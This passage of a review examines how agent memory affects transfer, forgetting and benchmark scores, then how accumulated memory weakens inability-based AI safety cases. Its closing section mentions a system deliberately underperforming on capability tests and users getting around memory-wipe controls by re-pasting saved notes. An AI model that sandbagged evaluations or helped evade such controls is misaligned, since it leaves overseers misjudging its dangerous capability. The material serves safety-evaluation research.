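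These numbers come from one set of episodes, and Lin and colleagues don't report building the memory twice in the same order. They reran one finished skill document 50 times on each of two test episodes, and the gains had standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.5. Noise in testing is therefore probably too small to explain the reversals, but chance differences in what the agent wrote to memory could explain part of them.

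### What a different order leaves in memory

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoutePrism*, traced how order affects what a memory store contains. They built a memory twice from the records of a user's past conversations, once in the listed order and once in reverse, without changing the records' text or dates. One of their memory methods grouped similar records and kept only the last record to arrive in each group.

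In their example, a user has four such records and later asks about drawing up a budget. The method puts all four in one group. In the listed order, it keeps a record about later financial activities, which lacks the evidence the agent needs. Reversing the order makes it keep the record about the budget, which has that evidence.

Across 63 questions, the two versions of the memory had almost no records in common. Xu and colleagues selected 33 questions for which one order had displaced a record that supported the correct answer. Accuracy was 88 percent with the record and 21 percent without it. Putting the record back restored accuracy to 88 percent, while adding an unrelated record of the same length raised it only to 28 percent. The 67-point drop overstates the average effect of order because the selected questions were all ones where the order had removed useful evidence.

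Average accuracy can also hide the effect of order. For another method, which kept only the three most recent records, reversing the order of experience changed many answers but moved average accuracy by only about 3 points, because new correct answers offset new errors.

Agents can also keep reusing an unreliable method that happened to work early. Ye and colleagues describe agents that couldn't load directions on a map website, so they estimated the distance from coordinates. The estimate sometimes passed, and the agents stored the trick. The earlier they stored it, the more often they retrieved it. When Ye and colleagues gave the note-writing step the grading criteria, error messages and clearer instructions, ReasoningBank's score in the first shuffle rose from 49.8 to 52.7 percent, still below the memory-free agent's 54.8 percent.

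The order of memories within a single prompt can also change the scores, separately from the order of tasks. *MemComposer* (2026) describes a task that an agent solved in four out of four trials with five memories arranged one way, and in none of four with the same memories sorted by similarity. Experiments that compare task orders should therefore keep the rule for arranging retrieved memories fixed.

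### How PATH-Bench builds a history

Fifty tasks have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, so nobody can test them all. Yang and colleagues instead build histories from tasks that are likely to help or harm performance on one recurring test task, which they call a probe. They start with 120 tasks from BigCodeBench and 120 from WildToolBench, a benchmark of conversations in which the agent must use several tools.

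To estimate whether task i helps with task j, they show a model task i as a worked example and measure how its score on j changes:

$$M(i,j) = S(j \mid i) - S(j \mid \varnothing)$$

They do this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.0, averaging five runs for each pair. Each model votes "helpful", "neutral" or "harmful" according to the sign of M. Two matching votes decide the label, and a pair with one vote of each kind is left out. Each test sequence then runs as follows:

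1. The agent attempts the test task with an empty memory. Call this score p(cold).
2. It works through five helpful tasks, the warm-up.
3. It attempts the test task again. Call this score p(warm).
4. It works through 100 more tasks, returning to the test task after every 6 to 12 of them. In a helpful history, 70 percent of these tasks come from the helpful set and the rest from the other two sets. A harmful history draws 70 percent from the harmful set.

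The agent never writes to memory while attempting the test task.

The labels for individual pairs are uncertain. Each vote depends only on the sign of M, so one extra success in five runs can decide it. The published agreement rates imply that all three models agreed on only about 29 percent of the labelled pairs on BigCodeBench and 23 percent on WildToolBench. Random votes split equally among the three options would give 14 percent.

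The labels predict effects better when tasks are grouped. Yang and colleagues put 3 to 12 BigCodeBench tasks with the same label into a prompt. Tasks labelled helpful raised the score on the test task by 9 to 14 points, those labelled harmful lowered it by 10 to 16, and random tasks raised it by 0 to 4. These results show that the labels predict the effect of examples in a prompt. They may not predict the effect on an agent with external memory, which may turn the same tasks into notes or skills, or never retrieve them.

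The helpful and harmful histories also contain different tasks, so comparing them reflects both the content and the order of experience. The pilot changed only the order.

### The formulas

If the agent attempts the test task n times, with scores p(1) to p(n), the first is p(cold) and the second p(warm). The three metrics use the remaining scores:

$$\mathrm{FWT} = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=3}^{n}\left[p(i) - p(\mathrm{cold})\right]$$

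$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=3}^{n}\max\left[0,\; p(i) - p(\mathrm{warm})\right]$$

$$\mathrm{FGT} = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=3}^{n}\max\left[0,\; p(\mathrm{warm}) - p(i)\right]$$

Forward transfer is fairly close to the 2017 version, but it tracks one task through a long history instead of averaging one score from each of many tasks.

Backward transfer differs more. The agent never studies the test task itself, so the starting point is its score after five related tasks. Losses count as zero instead of offsetting gains. Forgetting (FGT) counts losses and treats gains as zero, and it is measured from p(warm) instead of the best earlier score. It measures how much of the help from other tasks the agent loses. As explained earlier, random variation inflates both metrics.

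Backward transfer minus forgetting is the signed change since the warm-up, so the gain from the warm-up itself follows from the three published averages:

$$p(\mathrm{warm}) - p(\mathrm{cold}) = \mathrm{FWT} - \mathrm{BWT} + \mathrm{FGT}$$

### High transfer with heavy forgetting

Yang and colleagues tested eight agents, all running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. BGE-M3 RAG and HippoRAG-v2 retrieve past records. Clin, Agent Workflow Memory, SimpleMem and MemRL keep more structured memories, and AutoSkill and SkillClaw store skills. For each dataset and type of history, the agents went through 50 sequences, five times each. These are the results on BigCodeBench in percentage points, with the warm-up gains calculated from the formula above:

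| Agent | Helpful: warm-up gain | Helpful: FWT | Helpful: forgetting | Harmful: warm-up gain | Harmful: FWT | Harmful: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | +6.0 | +0.70 | 11.51 | +20.0 | +5.06 | 18.06 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | −0.4 | +4.59 | 5.32 | +17.2 | +7.03 | 16.15 |
| Clin | +5.6 | +3.22 | 10.13 | +16.8 | +6.99 | 16.16 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | −2.0 | −4.67 | 8.50 | −1.2 | −8.36 | 12.53 |
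| SimpleMem | −0.4 | +1.44 | 7.88 | +11.6 | +5.81 | 12.70 |
| MemRL | +3.6 | +0.77 | 9.00 | +8.0 | +5.35 | 10.61 |
| AutoSkill | +6.8 | +6.67 | 7.04 | +7.2 | +6.73 | 7.90 |
| SkillClaw | −0.4 | −1.89 | 7.99 | −1.2 | −4.74 | 11.10 |

Under harmful histories, HippoRAG-v2 has the highest forward transfer, at 7.03 points, but also 16.15 points of forgetting. The warm-up raised its score by 17.2 points, and over the next hundred tasks it lost an average of 10.2 of them (its forgetting minus its backward transfer of 5.99). It still scored 7 points higher than with an empty memory, a gain that the forgetting metric alone does not show.

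Six of the eight agents have higher forward transfer under harmful histories than under helpful ones. This is due to gains from the warm-up, the five helpful tasks that start every sequence. HippoRAG-v2 gained 17.2 points from the warm-up in the harmful condition and nothing in the helpful one. The two conditions probably use different test tasks, since the harmful condition requires tasks with many harmful partners and the helpful condition requires tasks with many helpful ones. The increase in HippoRAG-v2's forgetting from 5.32 to 16.15 therefore can't be attributed to the harmful tasks alone, because in the helpful condition it had no warm-up gain to lose.

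Yang and colleagues also plotted how scores changed over the first twelve attempts at the test task. Under helpful histories, five of the eight agents drifted below the score they had after the warm-up, and only HippoRAG-v2 and SimpleMem stayed clearly above it, by 5.2 and 2.0 points. Under harmful histories, all eight ended below it, by between 0.8 points for AutoSkill and 14.3 for BGE-M3 RAG. Helpful tasks can apparently interfere with each other as they accumulate, although 30 percent of the tasks in a helpful history came from the neutral and harmful sets.

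On WildToolBench, the warm-up barely helped, changing scores by between −3.0 and +1.1 points, so the reported forgetting of 1.8 to 5.7 points mostly can't be the loss of gains from the warm-up. Some agents still got worse over time, especially MemRL and AutoSkill, whose scores gradually fell under both types of history.

The method with the highest average score over all tasks also depended on the dataset. AutoSkill did best on BigCodeBench, with 73.9 percent under helpful histories, compared with 70.2 for the memory-free agent. On WildToolBench it fell slightly below the memory-free agent, and Clin did best, with 46.3 percent against 42.8. Yang and colleagues conclude that specific experience suits single-step coding and abstract rules suit longer tool use. The evidence for this is mixed. BGE-M3 RAG, which retrieves raw trajectories, scored 45.5 percent on WildToolBench, while Agent Workflow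 Memory, which uses abstract workflows, scored 42.9, about the same as the memory-free agent.

### The effect of the latest tasks

In a smaller experiment on BigCodeBench, the agent attempted the test task three times, working through a block of five tasks between one attempt and the next. Each block was either all helpful or all harmful, which gives four combinations. Yang and colleagues used 30 matched sequences with five runs each.

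A block of helpful tasks at the start raised the next score for all eight agents. Some agents gained nothing from the same kind of block in the main experiment, so the benefit must depend on the test tasks or on chance. After a harmful block, four agents improved and four got worse, including BGE-M3 RAG, which lost 14.7 points. Seven of the eight agents recovered when a helpful block followed a harmful one, and five lost part of their gains when the order was reversed.

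Yang and colleagues conclude that the most recent block dominates. The scores did change with the latest block, but harmful tasks could lower a score even if the agent gave all its experience equal weight. A stricter test of recency would use the same ten tasks in both orders and compare the final scores. If the agent did better when the helpful tasks came last, the difference would have to come from the order.

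### Filtering what the agent retrieves

Yang and colleagues then added a filter, Selective Experience Use, between retrieval and the model. Before each task, one LLM call compares everything the agent has retrieved with the task description. It keeps the material as it is, replaces it with a short summary of what applies, or discards it. The filter leaves the memory store unchanged, so the agent can still retrieve the same material for a later task.

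The filter was tested on HippoRAG-v2, Agent Workflow Memory and AutoSkill, using 20 of the 50 sequences. Forgetting fell in all twelve combinations of agent, dataset and history, by up to 16.8 points on BigCodeBench and by 0.5 to 3.8 points on WildToolBench. Forward transfer rose in ten of the twelve, and backward transfer showed no consistent change. AutoSkill's average score on BigCodeBench fell by 2.2 points under helpful histories and 3.3 under harmful ones. These drops are equal to most of its lead over the memory-free agent in the main experiment.

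With Agent Workflow Memory under harmful histories on BigCodeBench, forgetting fell by 13.07 points, but forward transfer rose by only 1.73 and backward transfer by 0.66. By the formula for the warm-up gain, the agent's score after the warm-up must have fallen by 12 points relative to its score with an empty memory. Forgetting therefore fell mostly because the agent started from a lower score, as its later scores hardly improved. The filter may have held back useful workflows early on, or chance may have contributed, since this starting score comes from only 100 attempts.

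### Which orders to test

All the agents in PATH-Bench use the same base model, which also supplied one of the three votes on whether tasks help each other. Another model might write different notes from the same history and benefit from different tasks. Ye and colleagues' results with three models suggest that order affects more than one model, though the size of the effect varied.

To estimate an agent's average performance, experimenters should use a new order for each memory build. Suppose average scores vary between orders with a standard deviation of 3 points, and between builds in the same order with a standard deviation of 2. Nine builds spread evenly over three orders then give a standard error of 1.9 points, while nine builds in nine orders give 1.2. Repeating an order is worthwhile when the experimenter wants to know how much of the variation comes from order and how much from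 chance. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) also examines how much of a ranking stays the same when the order changes, which is the relevant check when choosing between memory designs.

In a safety assessment, what the agent could do after the most favourable order matters more than its average over sampled orders. The best of 50 sampled sequences, scored again with fresh runs, would give a first estimate. This would still be a lower bound, since someone who deliberately chose the tasks and their order might find a much better sequence.

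## Whether experience on easier tasks raises success on harder ones

A memory can help an agent with tasks like those it has already done without helping it solve harder ones. Most of the transfer scores so far come from tasks of similar difficulty. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, one task family was harder than the other, but the memory-free agent already solved about half of the harder one. These scores don't show whether practising simple tasks lets an agent solve a harder task that it couldn't solve before.

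### Components first, then the combination

Suppose a household agent practises washing objects and heating objects, then has to put a clean, hot plate on the table. It must wash the plate before heating it, because washing a hot plate cools it. If the practice raises its success rate, the agent may have combined what it learned. But it may only have learned how to word its commands or where the kitchen is, which it could have learned from any task in the same house.

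The experiment therefore needs a control: an agent with the same amount of unrelated experience. In this invented example, the experimenter blocks writing to memory and tests every agent on the same held-out combined tasks:

| Practice before the test | Combined tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 200 unrelated tasks (finding books, switching on lamps) | 25% |
| 200 washing tasks | 32% |
| 200 heating tasks | 30% |
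| 100 washing and 100 heating tasks | 60% |

Practice on both components raises the score by 55 points, but unrelated practice alone raises it by 20. The other 35 points are the effect of relevant content. If A and B are the components and U is unrelated experience of the same total length, this effect is:

$$C = \mathrm{Acc}_{AB}(\varnothing \to A \to B) - \mathrm{Acc}_{AB}(\varnothing \to U)$$

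C can be large even if the agent has no special ability to combine skills. Suppose practice raises the chance of washing an object correctly from 0.5 to 0.9, and does the same for heating. For an agent that does one after the other, the chance of completing both rises from 0.25 to 0.81, or to 0.45 if it practices only one. The experimenter should therefore also test each component separately with the same memory. If the agent succeeds at each component 90 percent of the time but completes only 50 percent of the combined tasks, combining them lowers its success rate by 31 points from the expected 81 percent, perhaps because it retrieves only one of the two notes it needs.

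### New, more reliable or cheaper success

A higher score on hard tasks can mean that the agent solves tasks it never could before, succeeds more often on tasks it sometimes solved already, or reaches the same solutions faster. A single success rate doesn't distinguish these outcomes, but the difference matters when judging what an agent might become able to do.

The hardest result to establish is that memory lets an agent solve a task it could not solve without it. A memory-free agent that fails a task 20 times out of 20 could still have a success rate of up to 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Only a few tasks are designed to rule out success without memory, such as finding the silent transmitters in *Continual Learning Bench*, which leave no trace in the current scan.

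If an agent can check its work and try again, a higher success rate reduces the number of attempts it needs. For a 90 percent chance of at least one success, it needs 28 independent attempts at a success rate of 8 percent, but only six at 35 percent. The higher rate is far more valuable when the first failure rules out another attempt by breaking something or alerting someone.

Speed can also look like new ability. Suppose an agent without memory needs 20 steps to finish a task, but the test allows only 15, so it scores zero. If adding notes lets the agent finish in 12 steps, its score rises to 100 percent, even though it could already do the task given more steps. An experimenter can detect this by giving the memory-free agent a much larger step budget.

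### Early transfer between related tasks

*CLIN* (Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2023) tested an early agent that kept its memory from one task to the next. The agent ran on GPT-4 in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks, and wrote notes in the form "X is necessary to Y" or "X does not contribute to Y". After one task, it condensed its notes and attempted a related task in the same rooms, such as freezing a substance after boiling one. Its average score, which includes partial credit, was 13 points higher with the notes than without them.

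Majumder and colleagues chose related pairs because transfer from a random task can be very hard, and they didn't include an unrelated control. They attribute the gain to facts about the environment. For example, the agent needs to know that the apple juice is in the fridge both to boil it and to freeze it. In this case the agent is reusing one useful fact, not combining separate skills.

Two examples are closer to the question of whether easier tasks help with harder ones. An agent that had to make orange paint started outside and didn't know that the building had an art studio, so it tried to use other orange things, including an orange, and failed. It succeeded once it had a note about the studio from earlier exploration. But on boiling and freezing tasks, the scores were only 16 and 10 out of 100, even after practice in ten other versions of the environment and several more attempts.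 These tasks require regular temperature readings, which the agent had never managed to take, so it had no successful example to write down.

Later tests of the same memory design were less encouraging. PATH-Bench ran it on a 2026 model, where it lost roughly half the benefit it had gained from related programming tasks as it moved on to other work.

### Streams built for reuse

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., June 2026) compared two ways of building a task stream for coding, deep research and language reasoning. In its compositional streams, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones. For example, a function written for one coding task might become part of a larger program. Its "naive" streams don't guarantee that anything will be reusable.

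The compositional streams separated good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than the naive streams, which did little to distinguish them. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse. This may explain some of the small gains in earlier sections, since no memory design can reuse parts that never come up again. But a high score on a compositional stream depends on tasks that share parts, and a deployed agent's tasks may not.

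A naive stream isn't quite the unrelated control described above, because some of its tasks may share parts by chance. This overlap would make the benefit of reuse look smaller than it is. The comparison isolates the effect of earlier experience only if both streams end with the same test tasks.

*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five domains, each with 100 linked subtasks that get progressively harder. Working through them in sequence generally improved performance, but the gain varied a lot between models and domains.

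To reuse a part, the agent also has to find it. Hu and colleagues' agent failed with the clean bowl because it retrieved the record of a whole task that looked similar. *EmbodiExp* (2026) proposes searching separately for each subgoal. Its procedure fetches the closest entries, drops any whose requirements the current situation doesn't meet or whose result is already in place, and uses the best one left. It then checks whether the expected result occurred. With the hot plate, the procedure would drop an entry about washing once the plate was clean, and could then use one about heating.

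### Two household tasks before a longer one

*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the washing-and-heating design. Its agents work in a simulated home, where they look at an image and choose each action from a list. An interaction such as picking up a cup takes three steps: walking to the cup, looking at it and picking it up. A basic task contains two such interactions and an advanced task four, so their shortest solutions take 6 and 12 steps. The benchmark has 168 basic and 100 advanced tasks, and each advanced task draws on two to four of the six categories of basic task.

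Before each advanced task, the agent completed two related basic ones. It then had either the full record of those attempts in its prompt or a short skill summary that it had written itself. In the test it could take three steps more than the shortest solution. These are the success rates on the advanced tasks, in percent:

| Harness | Model | No learning | Past interactions in the prompt | Skill summary |
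|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Qwen3.8-Flash | 8 | 44 | 33 |
| Hermes | GPT-5.6-Terra | 11 | 16 | 34 |
| OpenClaw | Qwen3.8-Flash | 5 | 35 | 38 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.6-Terra | 12 | 39 | 22 |
| Codex | Qwen3.8-Flash | 4 | 34 | 33 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6-Terra | 11 | 52 | 26 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.8-Flash | 3 | 27 | 31 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6-Terra | 9 | 31 | 25 |

Practice raised success in every row. On average, success rose from 8 percent to 35 percent with past interactions and to 30 percent with skill summaries. The better format depended on the combination of model and harness. With GPT-5.6-Terra, past interactions did twice as well as summaries in Codex and less than half as well in Hermes. Each score comes from 100 tasks, so random variation in the test alone is unlikely to explain either gap.

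Huang and colleagues conclude that agents can transfer simple skills to new combinations, but another of their experiments makes other explanations hard to rule out. With Qwen3.8-Flash in Hermes and OpenClaw, one basic task raised success on advanced tasks from 8–10 percent to 28–40 percent, and using up to six produced no clear further gain. One basic task contains only two interactions, so it can't supply all four parts of an advanced task. If the agents were assembling solutions from parts, a second basic task should have helped.

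The agents may mostly have learned how the simulator works, such as having to look at an object before picking it up. With experience, the share of actions the simulator couldn't carry out fell by 13 to 20 percentage points. Practice on an unrelated basic task would probably have had much the same effect, but the main experiment didn't include that control.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose the agent chooses correctly with probability p at each step and every mistake costs one step. To finish an advanced task, it needs at least 12 correct choices out of 15:

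$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{k=12}^{15} \binom{15}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{15-k}$$

An agent that makes the correct choice at each step with probability p = 0.60 finishes 9 percent of the advanced tasks and 48 percent of the basic ones, which need six correct choices out of nine. Both figures are close to the results without learning, which were 3–12 percent on advanced tasks and 43–59 percent on basic ones. If p rises to 0.72, success on advanced tasks reaches 36 percent. A modest improvement at each step could therefore produce nearly all of the average gain without any new ability to combine skills.

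The calculation fits longer tasks less well. Huang and colleagues varied the number of interactions from three to six, using Hermes with Qwen3.8-Flash. As the number rose, success without learning fell from 28 to 4 percent, and success with past interactions fell from 72 to 32 percent. With p = 0.72, the formula gives 12 percent for six interactions. Some long tasks may be easier than others, or the experience may have helped in ways that a single per-step success rate doesn't capture.

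The experimenters also chose the related basic tasks and gave the agent the record of those tasks directly. An agent with a large memory store would have to find that record itself, and much of the transfer in earlier sections was lost at this retrieval step.

### From one research project to the next

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, agents work through streams of short machine-learning projects, such as forecasting electricity demand or finding the equation behind a set of measurements. Each stream has three to five projects that share some structure, and the agent normally has 30 minutes per project. A persistent agent keeps its conversation, code and files from one project to the next, while a reset agent starts each project in a new session with an empty workspace.

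The later projects aren't built from the earlier ones, so this is a test of related experience, not of composition. Its advantage is that it measures the start, the search and the final result separately. The search measure is an area under a curve: the best score found so far, averaged over the whole time budget, with zero before the first valid solution. The last three columns show the persistent agent's score minus the reset agent's, on a 100-point scale, over 32 projects:

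| Agent's model | Minutes to first valid solution, reset | Minutes to first valid solution, persistent | First solution | Search | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 11.1 | 7.7 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 8.5 | 6.1 | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.7 | 9.5 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 16.3 | 7.7 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 8.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

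Experience made the search more efficient for all five agents, mostly because they reached a valid solution sooner. Kimi K3 reached one about nine minutes earlier, which is nearly a third of the time budget. At a typical score of 73, those minutes would add about 22 points to the search measure, close to the reported gain of 21.3. When the curves start at each agent's first valid solution, only Sonnet 4.6 keeps a sizeable gain, of 6.6 points.

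The reset agents then nearly caught up. Averaged over the five models, the persistent agents' best solution was 24.0 points ahead after a quarter of the time, 15.7 ahead at halfway and 1.2 ahead at the deadline. In a separate test with GPT-5.6-Sol on one stream, a longer budget also shrank the persistent agents' final advantage.

Sonnet 4.6 is the exception, with a final gain of 7.6 points. Most of this comes from two of the nine project families, finding equations (41.2 points) and energy forecasting (18.5 points). The other seven average only 1.2. Almost every comparison uses one persistent run and one reset run, so a single bad reset run could account for much of a family's gain. Only GPT-5.6-Sol had repeats, and its search gain varied by up to 7.1 points over three of them, more than its average gain of 6.1.

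An agent that keeps its whole workspace can also reuse its old code, which saves time even if it has learned nothing general. The memory card test on the energy stream prevented this, because only the cards carried over between projects. The shuffled cards came from an unrelated stream, so they are close to the control that Huang and colleagues' main experiment lacks.

Compared with unrelated cards, relevant ones improved the first solution by 2.6 points for Opus 5, 3.9 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 5.9 for GPT-5.4, but made the search less efficient for all three. Sonnet 4.6's first solution was instead 2.9 points worse, and its search score was 25.6 points better. Relevant cards made little difference to the final results, except that GPT-5.6-Sol did worse with them. In one case, a very specific card led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of model, so an earlier success can evidently narrow an agent's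 search as well as speed it up.

### Levels that unlock one another

*Continual Learning Exam* has the most realistic progression from earlier to later work. Each of its 120 ladders consists of five assignments in one job, and the agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one ladder, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes that the team is missing, and later assignments draw on this list. The agent then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review and finally documents the faults for customers.

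The share of ladders completed falls steeply from level to level, but this is mostly a result of the gating. An agent that passed every level it reached with a probability of 0.7 would complete only 17 percent of the ladders. It is more informative to divide the number of passes at each level by the number of ladders that reached it. These are the resulting pass rates, in percent, for runs that allowed one revision after feedback:

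| Level | Claude Code, Opus 5 | Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 74 | 65 |
| 2 | 66 | 65 | 59 |
| 3 | 69 | 71 | 70 |
| 4 | 85 | 73 | 69 |
| 5 | 70 | 77 | 95 |

After level 2, the pass rates mostly hold steady or rise, even though the later levels have longer checklists and were designed to be harder. Learning from the earlier levels could explain this, but so could selection, because the agent reaches the later levels mostly on ladders where it does well. Suppose it passes each level 90 percent of the time on half the ladders and 40 percent on the rest. Its pass rate would rise from 65 percent at level 1 to 88 percent at level 5 without any learning.

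The ladders also make it hard to separate learning from ordinary dependence on earlier work. An agent that opens its own list of bug fixes at level 3 is using a file it needs, which doesn't show that it has become better at adapting fixes. The benchmark lets an experimenter start an agent at any level with the necessary files already prepared. Comparing that agent with one that worked through the earlier levels would measure how much doing those levels helps beyond producing the files. However, the main experiments always start at level 1.

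Feedback and a second submission raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 points, but this gain comes from retrying the same assignment, so it is little evidence of whether experience on easier assignments helps with harder ones. Completing more ladders can either lower or raise the cost of each one. With the second submission, Sonnet 5 completed 23 ladders instead of 8, and its total cost per completed ladder fell from about $28 to $22. Opus 5 completed 28 instead of 24, but its cost per completed ladder rose from about $17 to $26.

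### Why the gains differ so much

Related experience roughly quadrupled the success rate in the simulated home but barely changed the final results of the research projects. The time limits probably explain much of this difference. An agent in the home has 15 steps for a 12-step task, so it fails if it wastes more than three. An agent with 30 minutes for a research project can waste ten of them and still finish with a good solution. If the research projects had ended after a quarter of the time, experience would have appeared to help far more.

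Huang and colleagues tried larger step limits, and the gap between agents with and without experience was still substantial with six spare steps instead of three. But 18 steps is a tight limit for a 12-step task. These results don't show whether the memory-free agents would finish most of the advanced tasks with more steps, so the gain could be mainly in speed and reliability.

The gain from experience also depends on the model. In the research projects, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had the best results without experience, and their first and final solutions improved less than those of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the weaker models from the same companies. A model that can work out a good approach by itself gains less from notes about it. In the simulated home, both models started near zero, so they had far more room to improve.

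Memory design has less consistent effects. In the simulated home, neither past interactions nor skill summaries were consistently better, and relevant cards helped some research agents start well but slowed their search. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the Hermes harness passed an average of 28.2 percent of the levels and the OpenClaw harness 16.8 percent with the same six models, but the two differ in much more than memory.

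The studies with the strongest models provide the least evidence about composition. The research projects and the job ladders both include Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, while the simulated home used Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra, a cheaper version of Sol, and CLIN used GPT-4. Testing whether experience lets a strong model succeed where it previously failed requires tasks that it fails even with plenty of time. The job ladders offer some candidates, since Opus 5 got stuck on 92 of the 120 ladders even with feedback and a second submission. An experimenter could restart it many times at the levels where it got stuck, after relevant experience, after unrelated experience and with an empty memory.

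## What the metrics say about dangerous capability

Most of the experiments so far tested whether memory makes an agent better at useful work. For a harmful task, such as breaking into a power company's network, a developer may instead want to show that the agent can't do the task and won't learn to do it during use.

### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain until they decommission the system.

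Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, apply the method to AI. One of their four kinds of argument is inability, the claim that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer removed every restriction. The argument has these steps:

1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, lists the strategies that users or the system itself could use to cause the harm.
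2. The red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins. A system that fails them should also be unable to carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer fine-tunes it (trains it further) on demonstrations of how to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will keep failing the proxy tasks "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window".
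6. The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding strategies.

Memory could undermine the fifth step. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a system that can't develop biological weapons but then trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out the parts of the process it was missing. In their example the weights change, but an agent that took notes on those conversations would raise the same problem.

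*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such an argument for cyberattacks. One of its risk models is a person without technical skills who uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, which involve finding a string of text hidden in a computer system. The danger threshold is the score at which the AI would make that person as effective as an apprentice in cybersecurity.

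The template then covers under-elicitation, where a test score falls below the system's real ability. It attributes this either to evaluators not trying hard enough or to the system deliberately underperforming, and it assumes without evidence that there are no other important causes. But an agent with an empty memory can score below its real ability even if the evaluators were careful and the agent did its best, because it hasn't yet had the experience it needs to succeed. The template's list covers this case only if "not trying hard enough" includes failing to fill the memory first.

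*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of an even broader inability claim, that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". No test with an empty memory can support this claim by itself, because the claim covers every memory store anyone could attach to the model.

Arguments from inability will also stop working eventually. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and that later ones will need something else, because systems will eventually cross the thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A developer in that position can't argue that its model lacks those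 capabilities, regardless of how much memory adds. Memory matters most for a system just below the threshold.

### When a cold-start test is enough

A cold-start test begins with an empty memory. Let A(M) be the success rate on the hazardous task with memory state M, A(∅) the cold-start score and θ the danger threshold. The test can show that A(∅) is below θ. The fifth step of the inability argument needs more:

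$$\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} A(M) < \theta$$

Here 𝓜 is the set of all memory states that the agent could reach during the deployment window, the period that the safety case covers. Subtracting the cold-start score from both sides gives:

$$\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \left[A(M) - A(\varnothing)\right] < \theta - A(\varnothing)$$

The left side is the largest gain that any reachable memory could produce, and the right side is the margin of safety. If the agent scores 0.20 with no memory and the threshold is 0.70, the cold-start test is enough as long as no reachable memory adds 0.50 or more.

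A margin measured on the final score can be misleading, though. Suppose an agent has to get all ten steps of an attack right. With a 70 percent chance of success at each step, it completes the attack 3 percent of the time, which looks far from a threshold of 70 percent. If notes raise its success at each step to 97 percent, it completes the attack 74 percent of the time. Clymer and colleagues recommend also testing component tasks and easier versions, which would show how close such an agent is to the threshold.

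Researchers disagree about whether external memory belongs in this discussion. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), by Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that a safety evaluation loses its validity once a model's weights change during use. It treats memory and retrieval separately because an operator can delete a harmful document. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues including Barez, counts storage outside the model as one of three levels of continual learning, between learning within a single session and changing the weights.

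If an agent crosses the threshold with the help of its notes, it is capable of the task until someone finds and removes the right notes. Being able to delete entries is an advantage, but it doesn't make an inability argument valid. A developer who wipes every agent's memory once a month is relying on what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, which claims that a system is safe given certain restrictions. The developer has to show that users can't get around the wipe, for example by saving a copy of the notes and pasting it back into the prompt.

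The set 𝓜 also includes memories that the agent would not build up on its own. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026), users can now see, edit or delete anything Claude remembers, and the same memory persists across Anthropic's chat product and its desktop agent, Cowork. Someone who can edit a memory can presumably write useful instructions into it without waiting for the agent to learn them.

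### Reading the metrics against a threshold

Suppose that task 1 in the invented three-task matrix is hazardous and that the danger threshold is 0.70:

| Memory state | Score on the hazardous task | Average over the three tasks | Gain on the hazardous task | Share of the margin used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | – |
| After task 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | +0.40 | 100% |
| After tasks 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.52 | +0.45 | 113% |
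| After all three tasks | 0.60 | 0.58 | +0.30 | 75% |

A developer who tested the agent before release would get 0.30, and one who tested it again at the end would get 0.60. Both scores are below the threshold, but the memory state after task 2 is above it. (The state after task 1 is exactly on the threshold, so the developer should decide in advance whether 0.70 counts as dangerous.)

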